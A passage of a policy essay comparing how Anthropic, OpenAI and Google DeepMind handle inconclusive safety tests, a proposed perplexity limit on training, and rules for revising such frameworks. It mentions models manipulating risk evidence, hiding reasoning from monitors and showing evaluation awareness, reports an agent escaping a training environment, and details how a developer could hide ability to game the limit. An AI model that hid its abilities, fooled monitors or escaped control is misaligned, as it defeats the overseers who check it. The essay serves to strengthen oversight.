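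Requiring a strong argument is better than continuing to use a saturated test, because the developer has to replace the lost evidence. But the policy doesn't define how strong the argument must be. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may disagree widely about what good risk assessment is, and concludes that third parties should ideally decide which arguments are adequate. It also warns that AI systems may eventually do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, so reviewers would have to consider whether a model had manipulated the evidence.

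The sentence about strong arguments is also a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for sabotage but says that it "cannot make guarantees". Its earlier policy committed it to reducing its own risks to acceptable levels whatever its rivals did. It now argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. GovAI's researchers thought it better to be honest about such limits than to retain commitments that a company wouldn't follow in practice. They are right, but outsiders can no longer hold Anthropic to its earlier promise.

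Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal safety group reviews test results and recommends whether a model has reached "High" capability, which requires safeguards before release. When the tests are inconclusive, OpenAI has sometimes applied the safeguards anyway. In July 2025, it did so for its ChatGPT agent as a "precautionary approach", although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The framework also allows OpenAI to loosen, or in its words "adjust", its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

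Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses an early-warning "alert threshold". When a model reaches it, this triggers more testing and a response plan, even if nobody has shown that the model is dangerous. The framework offers less for models that may hide their reasoning. Google DeepMind proposed automated monitoring of what a model writes as it thinks, but acknowledged that a model able to reason in ways people can't monitor would require other methods, which researchers were still looking for.

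| Developer | Response when tests can't rule a danger out | Tighter | Looser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A "strong argument" from several kinds of evidence | Regular risk reports, with outside review of some | Some duties became recommendations to the industry in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Has treated models as High without definitive evidence | Clearer criteria for which dangers to track, from April 2025 | Persuasion dropped from the tracked dangers, and an exception if rivals lack safeguards |
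| Google DeepMind | More tests and a response plan once a model reaches the alert level | Manipulation added, and some large internal uses covered, in September 2025 | Safeguards presented as recommendations to the whole industry from February 2025 |

OpenAI's precaution is the easiest of the three responses to check, since anyone can see whether a company applied the safeguards it promised. It works well for biology, where safeguards already exist, but is much harder to apply to misaligned models, because no developer has proven safeguards against them. For those models, the only real option is the strong argument, whose value depends on who judges it.

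Anthropic's log also records the loss of a safety margin. The first policy required tests that would warn of danger before a model had been scaled up sixfold. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests weren't designed to establish this margin and that its methods couldn't predict it confidently. It had relied on observation and rough predictions, and it considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving smoothly with scale. In the same revision it lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing one round three days late. By August 2026 its risk report listed as a limitation that capabilities "might change suddenly with scale", which is when a safety margin matters most.

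Other changes strengthened outside checks. In April 2026 Anthropic let its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its public mission, request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. The company issued five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July.

### The proposal for a common limit

All these frameworks depend on tests of particular dangers. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a more general trigger. Developers would agree not to train models beyond a certain level of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, until they had better ways to understand and monitor AI.

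To calculate perplexity, an evaluator gives the model a text and records the probability *p* that the model assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The average of −ln *p* is the loss, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one half has a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower perplexity, so the proposed limit is a minimum.

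*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's forecast that "further transformative capabilities" will appear as the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Pachocki didn't know what they would be and thought today's tests might not look for them. He also expected more evaluation awareness. He thought developers should achieve certain things before going further, such as a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

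An overseer can track perplexity without guessing the next danger, so it might reveal a jump that existing tests would miss. But it can't identify the danger, so an overseer that sees the loss fall still has to find out what the model can do. The loss also has a lowest possible value, because no model can predict text perfectly, and Pachocki listed not knowing that value among the difficulties.

Altman and Brockman took up the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit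 should be, who would check it or what would happen to a developer that broke it. They said that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that it had lost ground to competitors because of the pause.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), in which he published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He considers loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. It doesn't account for reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, summarises two of Anthropic's objections: a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of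 reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and would give them time to find better training methods.

Existing models show how much reinforcement learning can add. As Lorica points out, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure the effect across open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, their capability scores rose 52 per cent as fast as those of the best open models, with an interval of 35 to 75 per cent. Ivanov doubts that the same can be assumed of the leading companies, but if it holds, a year under the limit would still bring about six months' worth of progress.

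Comparing companies raises a smaller problem. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a word equally well, with a total loss of 1.4. The average loss per token is 1.4 for a model that treats the word as one token, but 0.7 for a model that splits it in two. Evaluators can solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) also think that a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of texts for every company.

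Deliberate gaming is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every token with a Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A subtler version would give those tokens a probability of one in a billion. Each would add about 20.7 to the total loss, and if one token in 1,000 contained a Z, the average would rise by about 0.02, the whole width of the window in which Pachocki expects new abilities. An auditor would notice a missing letter, but perhaps not a weakness spread over thousands of rare words. Auditors would therefore need to see the training data and methods, and to retrain the model briefly to check for hidden ability.

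Ending the limit could also cause the problem it is meant to prevent, because developers could then make full use of the better training methods they found while it was in force. If the limit lasts a year and halves progress, about six months' worth of progress is held back until it ends. With a doubling time of four months, that is one and a half doublings, and a test with two doublings of headroom would lose three-quarters of it at once. Larsen and colleagues would reduce this effect by limiting research on training methods too, but that research would be much harder to inspect. Raising the limit in small steps, with a new round of tests after each, would be easier.

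Even so, they support the proposal, because it would slow development and give companies a first standard to improve on. Their position is reasonable if the limit is one trigger among several. A developer would have to stop and show its safeguards if it reached either the loss limit or a set score on a test of ability. The ability test would catch a model like o3. Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less than their exchange suggests, since Pachocki had asked for limits based on "perplexity and other measurements" and listed advances outside pretraining as a weakness.

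### Who gets to change the rules

Overseers need to be able to change rules quickly to respond to a jump, but developers need to know what the rules will be, because they may spend months training a model and can't redesign it the week before release. Fixing the procedure and letting the numbers change meets both needs. The FDA's plans do this well, and so would a law that named a reserve test in advance.

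Frequent revision also gives companies more chances to weaken a rule. If a company has a 20 per cent chance of relaxing an important duty at each revision, it has a 67 per cent chance of doing so at least once in five revisions. Anthropic's public log is a partial defence because anyone can see what changed, and SB 53 now requires large developers to publish their reasons for changes. But a company can publish its reasons without getting anyone's approval, so an outside body should have to agree to any change that loosens a duty before it takes effect.

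Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a published test can end up in a model's training data. But the proposals of late 2026 suggest that companies have kept more secret than they needed to. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki admitting that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, though he thought publication was worthwhile despite this. Anthropic published its own curve within weeks. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds figures on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk teams. They could tell the public whether a confidential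 test still works without revealing its questions.

An overseer should be able to tighten a rule faster than it can loosen one, because loosening a rule by mistake may cause permanent harm, while tightening one by mistake loses a developer some weeks of sales. A law could say: "The regulator may lower a danger threshold at once if it publishes evidence that a required test no longer works. The lower threshold lapses after 90 days unless an independent panel confirms it. The regulator may raise a threshold only after the panel has agreed and the public has had 60 days to comment." The 90-day limit makes it harder for a government to use a supposed test failure to punish a company it dislikes. If the evidence is too sensitive to publish, the panel should see all of it, and the public should at least learn which test failed and when the panel will decide.
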